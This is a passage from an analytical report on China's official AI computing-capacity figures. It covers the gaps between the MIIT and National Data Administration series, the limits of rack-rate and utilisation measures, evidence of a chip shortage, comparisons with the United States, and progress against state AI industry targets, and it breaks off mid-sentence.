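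According to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a site of this size, with hundreds of PFLOPS, can run models, or train and adapt those with around ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Training a large base model takes a cluster of 10,000 advanced chips. Thirteen average sites might together have that many, but the connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building.

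Some sites are much larger than the average. The number of clusters with at least 10,000 chips rose from 42 at the end of 2025 to 52 at the end of September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). If all 42 had exactly 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, they would have made up about 21% of the 1,590 EFLOPS. With H20s, they would have made up only 4%. The share could have been much higher if the clusters had more than 10,000 chips each.

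In those nine months, total capacity grew by 63% and the number of clusters by 24%. Ten new clusters of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs each would add 78 EFLOPS, less than a tenth of the national increase, so most of the growth must have come from clusters well above the minimum size, additions to existing ones, or smaller sites. Some clusters are certainly far above the minimum. For example, the computer maker Sugon showed a system for 100,000 chips in Shanghai, which would count as one cluster.

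### Two official series

MIIT has published a capacity figure every quarter since the end of 2025. The table starts with its figure for June 2025, which Huanqiu reported from a conference that August. The September 2025 amount is derived from MIIT's growth rate for the year to September 2026, which Zhou and Zhao (2026) gave as 146% in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*.

| End of | MIIT (EFLOPS) | Increase since the previous quarter shown | National Data Administration and its institute (EFLOPS) |
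|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2025 | 788 | – | 780 (announced in August) |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (derived) | 266 | – |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 | 1,590 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 | 1,880 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 | 2,400 |
| July 2026 | – | – | 2,450 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 | – |

The two series nearly matched until March 2026. The administration's head, Liu Liehong, gave the 780 figure in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), and CGTN (2026) reported the 1,880 figure.

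MIIT's and the administration's figures diverged in June. MIIT reported 2,185 EFLOPS in FP16, but Hu Jianbo, who heads a research institute under the administration, put capacity at 2.4 million PFLOPS, or 2,400 EFLOPS, which is almost 10% more. The report of Hu's speech comes from Internet Info Agency (2026), a minor outlet that mainly covers cars, so it would be weak evidence alone. But Gao and Xiang (2026), in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*, reported the administration's own figure for the end of July, 2,450 EFLOPS. That fits Hu's figure much better than MIIT's series, which would have been at about 2,320 EFLOPS in July if it rose steadily between June and September.

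The number format can't explain the gap, because both bodies specify FP16. Rounding can't either, since even 2.35 million PFLOPS would be 7.5% above MIIT's figure. The starting point was also the same, because Hu said capacity had grown by 50.9% since the end of 2025, which implies a base of 1,590 EFLOPS.

The administration most likely began to include facilities that MIIT leaves out, or learned of new ones sooner, but neither body appears to have explained the difference. Growth in the first half of 2026 was 37% by MIIT's figures and 51% by Hu's. As with the revenue estimates, growth rates should be calculated from a single series, and MIIT's covers more dates.

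### A doubling in six months

Between June and December 2025, MIIT's total rose by 802 EFLOPS, or 102%. Two-thirds of that increase came in the last quarter, which added far more than any other quarter in the table. Few people seem to have expected so large an increase. *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025), published by People's Daily in late August, cited an industry forecast of growth of just over 40% for the whole year.

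The reported growth could come from new equipment, better coverage of existing equipment, a change in how the ministry calculates the total, or a combination of these.

China certainly installed some new equipment. It had 10.85 million standard server racks in use in June 2025 and 13.73 million in December, an increase of 27%. A standard rack represents 2.5 kilowatts of power, so the extra racks amount to about 7 gigawatts. A million Ascend 910Cs, enough for most of the 802 EFLOPS, would need only about 1.5 gigawatts. The extra racks could have held the chips, but the increase doesn't show that they did. The two rack figures may also cover different things, since the June figure is for "computing centres" (算力中心) and the December figure is for "computing facilities" (算力设施), which sounds broader.

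Chip supplies are harder to reconcile with a doubling. An extra 802 EFLOPS equals about 810,000 H100s, 1.03 million Ascend 910Cs or 5.4 million H20s. Nvidia sold almost no H20s to China in that half-year. It reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for August to October 2025, enough for a few thousand chips, which would add less than 1 EFLOPS.

Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If all were 910Cs, they would add 156 EFLOPS. Kessler had reason to give a low number because he was defending the controls, and some private estimates were several times higher. But even 800,000 chips would add only 625 EFLOPS over the year, or about 310 in six months if Huawei delivered them evenly.

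Other Chinese chipmakers, smuggled Nvidia chips and chips that buyers had stockpiled before the restrictions tightened could all have helped fill the gap. A million stockpiled H20s would add 148 EFLOPS. Reaching 802 EFLOPS this way is possible, but it requires choosing high numbers for nearly every source.

Spending gives a similar result. China Daily (2026) reported that Guizhou, a south-western province with many data centres, nearly tripled its computing power in 2025 to more than 150 EFLOPS, over 90% of it for AI. The province invested more than 22 billion yuan in computing facilities that year. This is good evidence of real construction. The investment works out at about $31 million per EFLOPS added. At that price, the national increase in the second half of 2025 would have cost about $25 billion.

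IDC had forecast that China's AI server market would be worth $25.9 billion in 2025 and that capacity would grow by 312 EFLOPS. That implies $83 million per EFLOPS, far more than in Guizhou. At IDC's ratio, the official increase of 802 EFLOPS would have cost $67 billion. Guizhou's spending may leave out servers that cloud companies installed themselves, and IDC's forecast may have been too low. Still, if the whole official increase was new capacity, Chinese buyers must have spent much more than IDC expected or paid much less per EFLOPS.

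Better coverage could explain part of the rise. In August 2025 MIIT had just connected ten provincial-level regions to its China Computing Platform, which collects information on computing resources. The ten did not include Guizhou, Beijing, Guangdong or Inner Mongolia, which all have large data centres. In July 2026 the ministry said it was building an automated national monitoring system on the platform (Xinhua, 2026). If more regions joined in the autumn of 2025, officials could have found equipment that earlier totals had missed. The timing fits, but MIIT doesn't appear to have published a note on coverage that would confirm this.

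The National Data Administration has a separate monitoring platform, but the national total doesn't simply rise as more sites connect to it. From December 2025 to March 2026, monitored capacity grew by 513 EFLOPS while the total grew by about 290, so at least 220 EFLOPS of the newly connected capacity must already have been in the total. From March to July, the total rose by 570 EFLOPS, but monitored capacity rose by only 80. Officials evidently have other ways to count facilities that aren't connected, such as reports from local governments or operators.

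A change of method is the least likely main cause. Switching from dense to sparse ratings would double the contribution of many Nvidia chips without adding a single one, which makes it a tempting explanation for a figure that doubled. But a single switch would show up as one jump, and capacity rose strongly in both quarters and kept rising in 2026. MIIT also still uses its old figure as a base. It said capacity in June 2026 was up 177% from a year earlier, which leads back to 789 EFLOPS, almost exactly the original 788. If it had changed its method and recalculated earlier years, that base would probably have moved. (It could have changed the method without recalculating, and then the growth rate would be misleading.)

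China probably installed a lot of equipment in late 2025, and the official count probably also became more complete. It is therefore safer to say that recorded capacity doubled than that China doubled its computing power. The growth rates of 177% for June 2026 and 146% for September 2026 call for the same caution, because both compare a later total with one from before the jump was over.

### IDC's forecasts and revision

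IDC's capacity estimates are useful here because they don't depend on reports from data centres. IDC calculates them from its own data on sales of servers with AI chips and the chips' FP16 ratings. It forecast 1,037.3 EFLOPS for 2025, up 43% from 725.3 in 2024. The official figure was 53% above the forecast.

IDC has since raised its estimate for 2025. A summary of IDC's 2026 edition, published in September, gives 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, up 87.9% from 2025. That implies about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, which is 32% above the original forecast and 14% below the official figure.

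| | 2025 (EFLOPS) | 2026 (EFLOPS) | 2027 (EFLOPS) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IDC, edition written in 2023 | – | – | 1,117 |
| IDC, 2025 edition | 1,037 | 1,460 | 2,020 |
| IDC, 2026 edition | 1,371 (derived) | 2,577 | – |
| MIIT | 1,590 | 2,592 (end of September) | – |

IDC has raised its forecast substantially with each revision. In 2023, it expected China to reach 1,117.4 EFLOPS in 2027, a level the official count passed in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布*, reported the release of the latest forecast on 21 September, and nine days later MIIT's total was already slightly above IDC's figure for the whole year. IDC now expects 10,524 EFLOPS in 2030.

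The forecasts in these reports have so far been too low, even though IDC publishes them with Inspur, which sells more servers when customers expect demand to grow.

The revised estimate supports the official total for the end of 2025 better than it supports the speed of the rise. A 14% gap is modest for two totals calculated so differently. But if IDC's 2024 figure still stands, its total grew by about 646 EFLOPS in all of 2025, while MIIT's grew by 802 in six months. If IDC's total grew steadily, it would have been roughly 1,000 EFLOPS in the middle of 2025, well above MIIT's 788. MIIT's June 2025 figure may therefore have been too low, in which case part of the later doubling was a correction.

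## How much of the computing capacity is used, and how it compares abroad

The 1,590 EFLOPS total doesn't show how much of the installed equipment is in use. The ministry's only figure for use, 71.4% in June 2026, is well above other widely quoted estimates of 30% and 37%. All three could be right because they measure different things.

### What the 71.4% measures

Xie Cun announced the figure at MIIT's press conference of 20 July 2026. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026) gives the Chinese term as 整体上架率, the "overall rack rate" of the country's computing facilities. The Beijing Municipal Government's glossary of data-centre terms, *名词解释* (2022), defines 上架率 as the number of racks (the metal frames that hold servers) in use divided by the total number.

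The 71.4% therefore measures how full the data centres are. It doesn't show whether customers have rented the machines or whether the chips are busy, and it may not show whether the servers are switched on. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) describes the rack rate as a check on whether cabinets contain equipment, and treats the share of equipment kept running as a separate measure.

One translation makes the meaning of the 71.4% figure unclear. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026) accurately calls it the "overall rack utilization rate". Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) shortens this to "overall utilization rate" and puts it directly after the AI capacity figure, so readers could easily conclude that AI chips were busy 71.4% of the time.

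The rate covers ordinary data centres as well as AI equipment. If AI and ordinary data centres had equal numbers of racks, the AI ones could be 50% full and the ordinary ones 93% full, and the average would still be about 71.4%. MIIT does not appear to have published a separate rate for AI.

The 71.4% rate is the share of racks that hold equipment, so it shows how much room is left. China had 14.45 million standard racks in March 2026, according to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). If 28.6% of them were empty, that was about 4.1 million racks. Multiplying 1,590 EFLOPS by 71.4% would not give the capacity in use, because empty racks hold no chips and are already excluded from the EFLOPS total.

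Different measures of use can give very different figures for the same centre. Suppose a centre has space for 125 servers with eight chips each, and has installed 100 of them. One company has rented all 800 chips for a year. It runs jobs on them half the time, and during those jobs the chips perform 40% of the operations they are rated for.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Rack rate | 100 of 125 places filled | 80% |
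| Share of chips rented | 800 of 800 | 100% |
| Share of chip-hours in use | Half of all hours | 50% |
| Work done as a share of rated speed | 50% × 40% | 20% |

This centre could accurately be described as either fully rented or 80% unused. The tenant may have good reasons for leaving chips idle, such as preparing data between training runs or keeping a reserve for busy periods, but another company would still find none available there.

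The 40% is realistic. In its November 2025 report on AI computing infrastructure, CAICT considers it good for a cluster to achieve 40% to 50% of its rated operations while training a model. Even a well-run cluster that never stopped would therefore do half or less of what its EFLOPS rating suggests.

### How often the chips are idle

The 37% comes from CAICT. Huxiu's July article cites CAICT as reporting that about 3.8 billion card-hours of AI computing (one card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour) were supplied in 2025 and 1.4 billion were used, or 36.8%. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (Guo, 2026), a commentary for Yicai, calls this the actual utilisation rate of the country's AI computing.

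It almost certainly covers much less than that. A chip that is available all year supplies 8,760 card-hours, so only about 434,000 chips would supply 3.8 billion card-hours in a year. CAICT's November report cites an IDC figure of more than 2.7 million AI chips sold in China in 2024 alone. Even if all 434,000 chips were as fast as an H100, their combined capacity would be 429 EFLOPS, little more than half of the 788 EFLOPS that MIIT counted in mid-2025.

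CAICT's 36.8% figure may cover only computing that centres offer to outside customers. It may come from CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）*, a study of AI computing sold over the internet, which would fit that narrower count. Such a count would leave out most of the chips that companies such as ByteDance buy for their own products, and those are probably among the most heavily used. The figure is good evidence of weak demand in part of the market, but applying it to all 1,590 EFLOPS isn't justified.

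The 30% figure comes from the research institute of Inspur, a server maker, and from Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud. Zhang told a conference in Shanghai that AI chips in Chinese centres averaged less than 30% utilisation. Zhang calculated this by multiplying the chips' efficiency (60% of their potential) by their average load (50% of a full one). Tencent Cloud sells computing and advice on using it, so it benefits if customers think they are running their own chips badly.

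Huxiu's July article overstates the waste when it concludes that 70 yuan of every 100 spent on computing is wasted. By Zhang's own formula, part of the loss comes from chips that are working, but below their rated speed. If the 30% is a share of rated operations, it is about two-thirds of the level CAICT considers good for a training cluster running without a break.

Higher estimates of idle capacity have weaker support. According to Guancha, a JP Morgan report mentioned data suggesting that as many as 80% of China's data centres might be idle. Guancha objects that this figure combines ordinary data centres with AI ones. It also resembles a figure that MIT Technology Review reported from Chinese media in March 2025, which covered only newly built computing resources. In July 2025 Reuters reported utilisation of 20% to 30%, but its sources were describing only some data centres.

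The better evidence is about particular kinds of centre. CAICT's November report found large differences in load and singled out centres led by local governments or state-owned investment platforms, saying their benefits still needed to improve. The criticism is notable because CAICT is a ministry institute that mostly promotes the industry. Guancha describes one centre in western China with about a thousand chips, where less than half the rack space was filled and the installed servers were less than 30% used, so less than 15% of the planned capacity was in use. Running the centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year.

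Some public centres do much better. According to CAICT's report, the Ningbo AI supercomputing centre has a usage rate of more than 80%, and a county-level centre in Lichuan, Hubei, was over 80% filled within three months of adding DeepSeek's models. CAICT chose these as examples of success, so they don't show how much of its capacity a typical centre uses.

Guo's breakdown by size suggests that the largest sites also leave many chips idle. Centres with at least 10,000 chips generally have rack rates above 70%, but use only 25% to 40% of their servers' capacity. Among centres with thousands of chips, the leading projects reach 60% to 85%, while most state-owned and western ones reach 25% to 45%. The 10,000-chip centres most resemble the invented example because many have long-term contracts, according to Guo.

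### Evidence of a shortage

Most of the people who describe a shortage have a commercial interest in saying so. Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president of the AI chip designer Moore Threads, told Yang (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, that demand for computing exceeded supply. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said on an earnings call that almost no cards in Alibaba Cloud's servers were idle. Alibaba rents out those servers, and investors want to hear that it can rent out more.

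Zhou Zhifeng of Qiming Venture Partners invests in AI chips, but gave Yang more specific evidence. One large Chinese technology company, which Zhou didn't name, spent more than 50 billion yuan on computing in 2025 and had budgeted six times as much for 2026. Servers that once cost 3 million yuan were selling for more than 10 million. Zhou cited these prices as a sign of irrational behaviour in an overheated market, so they may reflect hoarding and speculation as well as real need.

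Prices abroad rose too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips for immediate rental had sold out. This is better evidence than an executive's opinion, but it describes the international market. Chinese companies compete for capacity there, though export controls keep it partly separate from China's own market.

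Chip supply is also a problem. Huxiu's September article estimates that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could produce about 2.6 million AI chips a year on its most advanced lines, against demand for more than 4.2 million Chinese-designed ones, a shortfall of 38%. The shortfall is in new chips, so it can exist even when older ones are idle.

Guo mistakenly finds a computing shortage of about 17% by comparing China's 2,185 EFLOPS in June with "demand" of 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026. The second figure is IDC's forecast of China's capacity for 2026. The difference is equipment that IDC expected China to install by the end of the year, not unmet demand.

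### Why idle chips don't relieve the shortage

A company that needs computing can't use just any chip. *算力供给* (2026), an article in Banyuetan, a magazine run by the Xinhua news agency, blames a structural mismatch in resources that has several parts.

Software may be the most important factor in whether capacity is used. According to Guo, centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips have more business than they can handle, while most centres with smaller brands' chips are idle. Many new centres bought chips from a range of Chinese suppliers because of the export controls. Guancha argues that most of these chips can run large models, but that customers won't pay for the work of switching to them.

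Huxiu's July article says that new generations of chips now arrive about every 12 months, and that many centres will not recover their costs before their equipment is outdated. Yet Guo reports that the market has valued some high-end cards at 70% of their original price after five years. An old chip with good software and plenty of memory may still be in demand when a newer one from an obscure brand isn't.

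Small sites have a further disadvantage. Guancha says that a cluster of 1,000 chips with slow connections and crude scheduling may do less useful work than a well-tuned one with 200. Many local centres were planned in 2023 and 2024, when officials expected companies everywhere to train their own large models. Most companies now want to adapt or run existing models instead. Smaller sites can do both, but customers for this work care more about response times, running costs and technical support than about cluster size.

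Location affects response times. ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026) gives Xie's regional breakdown of capacity for June 2026. Guo compares this breakdown with market estimates of where demand is, but doesn't say who made them.

| Region | Share of AI capacity | Estimated share of demand | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| East | 55.9% | 74% | −18.1 |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% | −1.4 |
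| West | 32.6% | 11% | +21.6 |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% | −2.1 |

By these figures, 21.6% of the national total, or about 470 EFLOPS, is in the west without matching local demand. Some of it can serve the east by handling long training runs, where a delay of a tenth of a second doesn't matter, but that delay is too long for a self-driving system. Guo says signals from some regions take as long as 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, while the most demanding uses need about five.

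Some data centres in the west are in use, however. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is close to Beijing, has cheap electricity and has attracted several of the largest technology companies. Huxiu's September article says the city's data centre capacity grew from 1.2 gigawatts in 2025 to 12.5 in June 2026. The later figure includes planned sites while the earlier one covers only those online, so actual growth was smaller.

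Local officials had reasons to build anyway. The same article says that governments judge projects by investment, number of racks and PFLOPS, whereas operators care about card-hours sold and the cost of running models, so an official can meet every target by building a centre that no customer wants. It also reports that China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Its evidence, mainly national averages and one western site, is not enough to support its claim that over half of the 500 stand empty.

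### Monitoring, links and resale

The government already collects more information than it publishes. In 2025 three national bodies, including MIIT and the National Data Administration, ordered a survey of computing facilities. In its notice on the survey (2025), the Shanghai economic commission told companies to report rack rates, chip numbers and the share of Chinese chips as of midnight on 31 March. The notice's list of topics does not mention how much the chips were used.

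Live monitoring could fill that gap. According to ITHome, Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said in July 2026 that 70% of the country's computing resources were in a database that shows the National Data Administration each centre's operating status. According to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), MIIT announced in September that it had achieved coordinated national monitoring. If these systems record chip use, officials could publish a national rate for AI equipment, which would be far more informative than the 71.4%.

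The ministry is also trying to connect idle chips with distant customers. It has overseen more than 70 high-capacity links around the national computing hubs in two years, which improved network performance between those hubs by 10%. It has also approved 17 regional nodes for exchanging computing power. CAICT's November report describes a test in which China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart and kept more than 95% of the performance of a single cluster. Unicom used its own optimised network for the test. Combining different brands of chip is harder, and Guo says efficiency drops sharply when they have to work together.

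For small companies, the obstacle is often finding and paying for a few chips at a time. China Electronics News (2026) reports Xie's plans for "computing supermarkets", where customers can choose among suppliers, and for standards on pricing and service quality. There are also "computing banks". Cities had already tried similar services:

- Shanghai's platform had brought together more than 18 EFLOPS by July 2025, including capacity in Hunan and Xinjiang. CAICT puts the city's own total at 100 EFLOPS.
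- Wuxi's platform had pooled about 3.6 EFLOPS from 20 centres. It had served 17 companies, which paid about 24 million yuan in all.

The Wuxi revenue is less than the annual running costs of the single western centre that Guancha describes, so reselling had barely begun to solve the problem there. Hohhot, another data-centre city in Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for vouchers that companies can spend on computing, according to Lian (2026) in *China Information News*. Vouchers raise the number of card-hours used, but we can't tell from that usage whether customers would have paid the full price.

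The state has tried to limit new construction too. Under the national action plan on green data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), a city should in principle not plan new large data centres if the overall rack rate of its established ones is below 50%. This gives cities a reason to fill racks, but not necessarily to make full use of the chips in them.

### Use of chips in other countries

Guo contrasts China's 36.8% with North America, where only 1% of data-centre space is expected to be vacant. The comparison is unfair, because the Chinese figure measures chip-hours and the North American one measures space. The closest Chinese equivalent is the 28.6% of racks not in use, which is still far higher than 1%. Even these two figures don't match exactly, because a rented hall can contain empty racks.

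Low use of AI chips is also common outside China. Jiqizhixin's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026) reports a survey by the American technology publication VentureBeat, in which 79% of 385 respondents from organisations with 100 or more employees said their organisation's AI chips were idle at least half the time. The share stayed between 77% and 81% over three months. These figures are respondents' own estimates, and the survey provides little information about the cloud companies that own most of the chips. Many of these businesses had bought chips for fear of missing out and then lacked the skills or projects to use them, much like China's local governments.

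### China's share of the world's AI computing

The United States does not appear to publish an official total like China's, so comparisons depend on independent estimates. In April 2025, the research institute Epoch AI compiled one of the best-known estimates from public information on about 500 AI supercomputers. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of these systems' combined performance and China had about 15%. These shares could be quite inaccurate, because Epoch AI estimated that its dataset covered 10% to 20% of the world's total and Chinese companies disclose little about their systems.

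Guo gives similar shares for the end of 2025: 68.9% for the United States, 14.5% for China, 6.1% for Europe and 1.2% for Japan. Guo doesn't name the source. The figures may come from the same kind of data, so they can't count as independent confirmation.

In January 2026, Epoch AI instead used chipmakers' sales to estimate that the world's stock of AI chips exceeded 15 million H100 equivalents. Sales data cover chips in places that no one has publicly described, but they also include some that buyers haven't installed yet. Smuggling also makes it hard to tell which country the chips ended up in.

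These estimates give a rough check on the official Chinese total, which is about 1.6 million H100 equivalents if it uses ordinary, dense ratings.

| Basis for China's capacity at the end of 2025 | H100 equivalents (million) |
|---|---:|
| Official total, if it uses sparse ratings | 0.8 |
| IDC's revised estimate | 1.4 |
| Official total, if it uses dense ratings | 1.6 |
| 14.5% of Epoch AI's world total | 2.2 |

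The official total is within this range, and the share-based estimate is higher, so there is no sign here that China greatly exaggerated its capacity. But the agreement is loose. The last row combines a share of uncertain origin with a world total from a different method, and either could easily be off by a third.

China's rank is much more certain than its total capacity. According to Huxiu's September article, the National Data Administration says China ranks second in the world. By Guo's figures, China has more than twice as much AI computing as all of Europe and 12 times as much as Japan. Even if the official total were double the true amount, China would probably still be ahead of every country except the United States.

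China's second-place ranking doesn't show how far it trails the United States. Guo's shares imply that the United States has 4.8 times China's capacity. Applying the American share to Epoch AI's world total gives 10.3 million H100 equivalents, or 6.4 times the official Chinese figure. The most reasonable estimate is that the United States had roughly five or six times China's capacity at the end of 2025. The lead was larger if the official Chinese total uses sparse ratings.

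These comparisons mostly go by where chips are located, but their users may be in another country. Chinese companies have built and rented computing capacity abroad, partly to get chips they can't easily buy at home. Huxiu's September article puts total investment in computing in the Malaysian state of Johor at $49 billion, a third of it with Chinese backing. If that third had all been spent on equipment at the $83 million per EFLOPS implied by IDC's forecast for China, it would have bought almost 200 EFLOPS, about 12% of the official total. The real amount is smaller, because much of the money will have gone on land, buildings and power, or remains unspent. Chinese companies can use this capacity to train and run their models, but it doesn't belong in the 1,590 EFLOPS.

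## Setting the figures against China's policy targets

Officials mostly use the three figures to show that AI is driving growth and that government policy is working. When Li Lecheng repeated the 1.2 trillion yuan figure in March 2026, Xinhua called AI a "powerful driver" of economic development. Li also mentioned more than 300 humanoid robot products and China's first place in downloads of open-source models.

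Growth alone doesn't show that a policy worked. Official targets are a standard for judging the figures only where both measure the same thing.

### The 2017 targets

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set targets for both the core AI industry and the related industries it was expected to help grow.

| Target year | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
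|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

If CAICT's estimate uses the same definition, China's core industry was three times its 2025 target and passed the 2030 target five years early.

The plan's Chinese text uses the same phrase as recent announcements, 核心产业规模 ("scale of the core industry"), but doesn't define it. The 2030 goal describes an industrial chain of core technologies, key systems, supporting platforms and applications, which sounds much like CAICT's three segments. Elsewhere, the plan lists the AI industries to develop: software and hardware, robots, vehicles, virtual and augmented reality, smart devices, and components for connected devices.

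The State Council can't have meant to count all of these products at full price. At an assumed 1,500 yuan each, 100 million phones would have been enough to meet the 2020 target, and China was making more than a billion phones a year.

The definition also seems to have widened since 2017. The plan covers computing centres in a separate chapter on infrastructure, whereas CAICT's foundation segment appears to include computing. Older estimates also imply suspiciously fast growth. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cited an iiMedia estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017. iiMedia's forecast for 2025 was 69 times as high, which implies average growth of 70% a year, compared with about 40% in each of the last two years. The generative AI boom began only in late 2022, so part of the increase probably comes from a broader definition.

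The table compares both core targets with several measures of the industry in 2025. The third row excludes CAICT's whole foundation segment. The fourth repeats the earlier illustration of value added, which is relevant because Caixin Global described the targets as the industry's value "to the economy".

| Measure of the industry in 2025 | Billion yuan | Above 400 billion? | Above 1 trillion? |
|---|---:|---|---|
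| CAICT, unrounded (derived) | 1,275 | Yes | Yes |
| iiMedia forecast | 1,046 | Yes | Yes |
| CAICT without foundations | 782 | Yes | No |
| Value added (illustration) | 460 | Yes | No |
| GlobalData forecast | 173 | No | No |

Removing all the foundations is too strict, because the plan's list of AI industries includes graphics processors. Even so, the core industry passes the 2025 target on every measure except GlobalData's very narrow one. The 2030 result is much less secure, because the industry would miss that target if more than about a fifth of CAICT's total lies outside what the State Council had in mind in 2017.

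CAICT's estimate for 2025 exceeds the 2030 target, but saying that China met its 2030 AI goal five years early would overstate this, partly because of the definition. The State Council also wanted China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with world-leading theory and technology, and revenue figures don't measure that.

### The 10 trillion yuan figure for 2030

A newer official figure covers AI-related industries. Zheng Shanjie, head of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said they would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of the 2026-2030 planning period, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). The article doesn't specify which industries he meant.

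The amount is the same as the 2017 target for related industries, so Zheng may have been repeating that target. The new national plan's table of 20 main indicators, translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, doesn't include the figure, although China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan* links it to the plan. So "official expectation" is a safer description than "target in the five-year plan".

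Zheng almost certainly didn't mean the core industry alone. It would have to grow by 51% a year for five years to get from 1.275 trillion yuan to 10 trillion. The NDRC expected growth of 30% or more in 2026, and five years at 30% would bring it to about 4.7 trillion.

If "related industries" still has its 2017 meaning, 10 trillion yuan may be a very easy goal. The State Council expected these industries to be 12.5 times the size of the core in 2025. Applying that ratio to CAICT's estimate gives almost 16 trillion yuan, well above the amount Zheng gave for 2030. Either the ratio was wrong or today's core industry includes businesses that the State Council would have called "related".

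Estimates of China's "core" AI industry differ widely. Ma (2026), in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, reported that CCID put the "core industries for smart economy", which the article also calls the "AI core sector", at 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025. That is almost four times the figure from CAICT, another institute under the same ministry. CCID forecasts 12.6 trillion for 2030, which implies growth of 21% a year and a total above 10 trillion in 2029. Comparing CAICT's 1.2 trillion for 2025 with CCID's 12.6 trillion for 2030 would wrongly suggest tenfold growth, when CCID forecasts less than threefold growth.

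Zheng gave a second 10 trillion yuan figure on the same day. Xinhua's *China's emerging pillar industries to surpass 10t yuan in 2030* (2026) reports that it covers six industries: chips, aerospace, biomedicine, low-altitude aviation, new energy storage and intelligent robots. Together they were worth nearly 6 trillion yuan in 2025. The two figures shouldn't be added, since chips and robots could easily belong to both groups.

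### Targets for using AI

Recent policies put more weight on how widely people and companies use AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the "AI Plus" opinions, covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. It sets a goal of more than 70% penetration for new-generation smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered a "smart society". The 2027 goal for the core industries of the "intelligent economy" is only that they be "growing rapidly", with no target in yuan.

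The 70% has no stated denominator. It could mean the share of people who use such a device or agent, the share of companies that do, or the share of new devices that have AI functions. These measures would give very different results. If every new phone had AI functions and people replaced their phones every four years, AI phones would make up 100% of sales after one year but only about 25% of phones in use.

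MIIT and seven other government bodies set more concrete goals in the "AI + manufacturing" plan, which MIIT posted in January 2026. By 2027 they want:

- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical uses of AI that other manufacturers can copy
- two or three globally influential companies that lead their ecosystems, and 1,000 benchmark companies.

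The plan also calls for China's AI industry to rank among the largest in the world, again without giving an amount. It directs officials to "conduct AI industry size estimation" and set up measures for monitoring the use of AI.

The national five-year plan has no target for the size of the AI industry among its main indicators either, but it mentions AI far more often than the previous plan did. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions, up from six.

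The plan's closest indicator is the value added of core digital industries, which is targeted to rise from 10.5% of GDP in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. The plan classes this target as "anticipatory" rather than binding. Based on the 2025 GDP total in NDRC (2026), one percentage point equals 1.4 trillion yuan of value added, more than the AI industry's estimated revenue.

AI could still contribute noticeably to the increase. Suppose its value added was 0.33% of GDP in 2025, as in the earlier illustration, and grew by 30% a year while GDP grew by 5% before adjusting for inflation. AI would then make up about 0.96% of GDP in 2030. That gain of 0.6 percentage points would be a little under a third of the planned rise, and other digital businesses would have to supply the rest.

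### The 30% of manufacturers that use AI

According to Xinhua, Li Lecheng said that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual main-business turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The figure excludes smaller factories, which are probably less likely to use AI, so it would be wrong to apply it to all Chinese manufacturers.

Xinhua's report doesn't explain what counts as adopting AI. A factory with one AI camera for checking parts might count the same as one that uses AI to plan all its production. The share also gives a company with 50 workers the same weight as one with 50,000, so it doesn't show how much of China's manufacturing output depends on AI.

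The 30% is a share of larger manufacturers, so it does not measure progress towards the 70% target for 2027, which is for the penetration of devices and agents. It is also not comparable with CAICT's 25.9%, which is manufacturing's share of large-model application cases.

### The path to 9,800 EFLOPS

Computing is the one area of the three where the ministry has set a new numerical target for the same indicator. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports it from MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communications industry. The required annual growth from the end of 2025 is:

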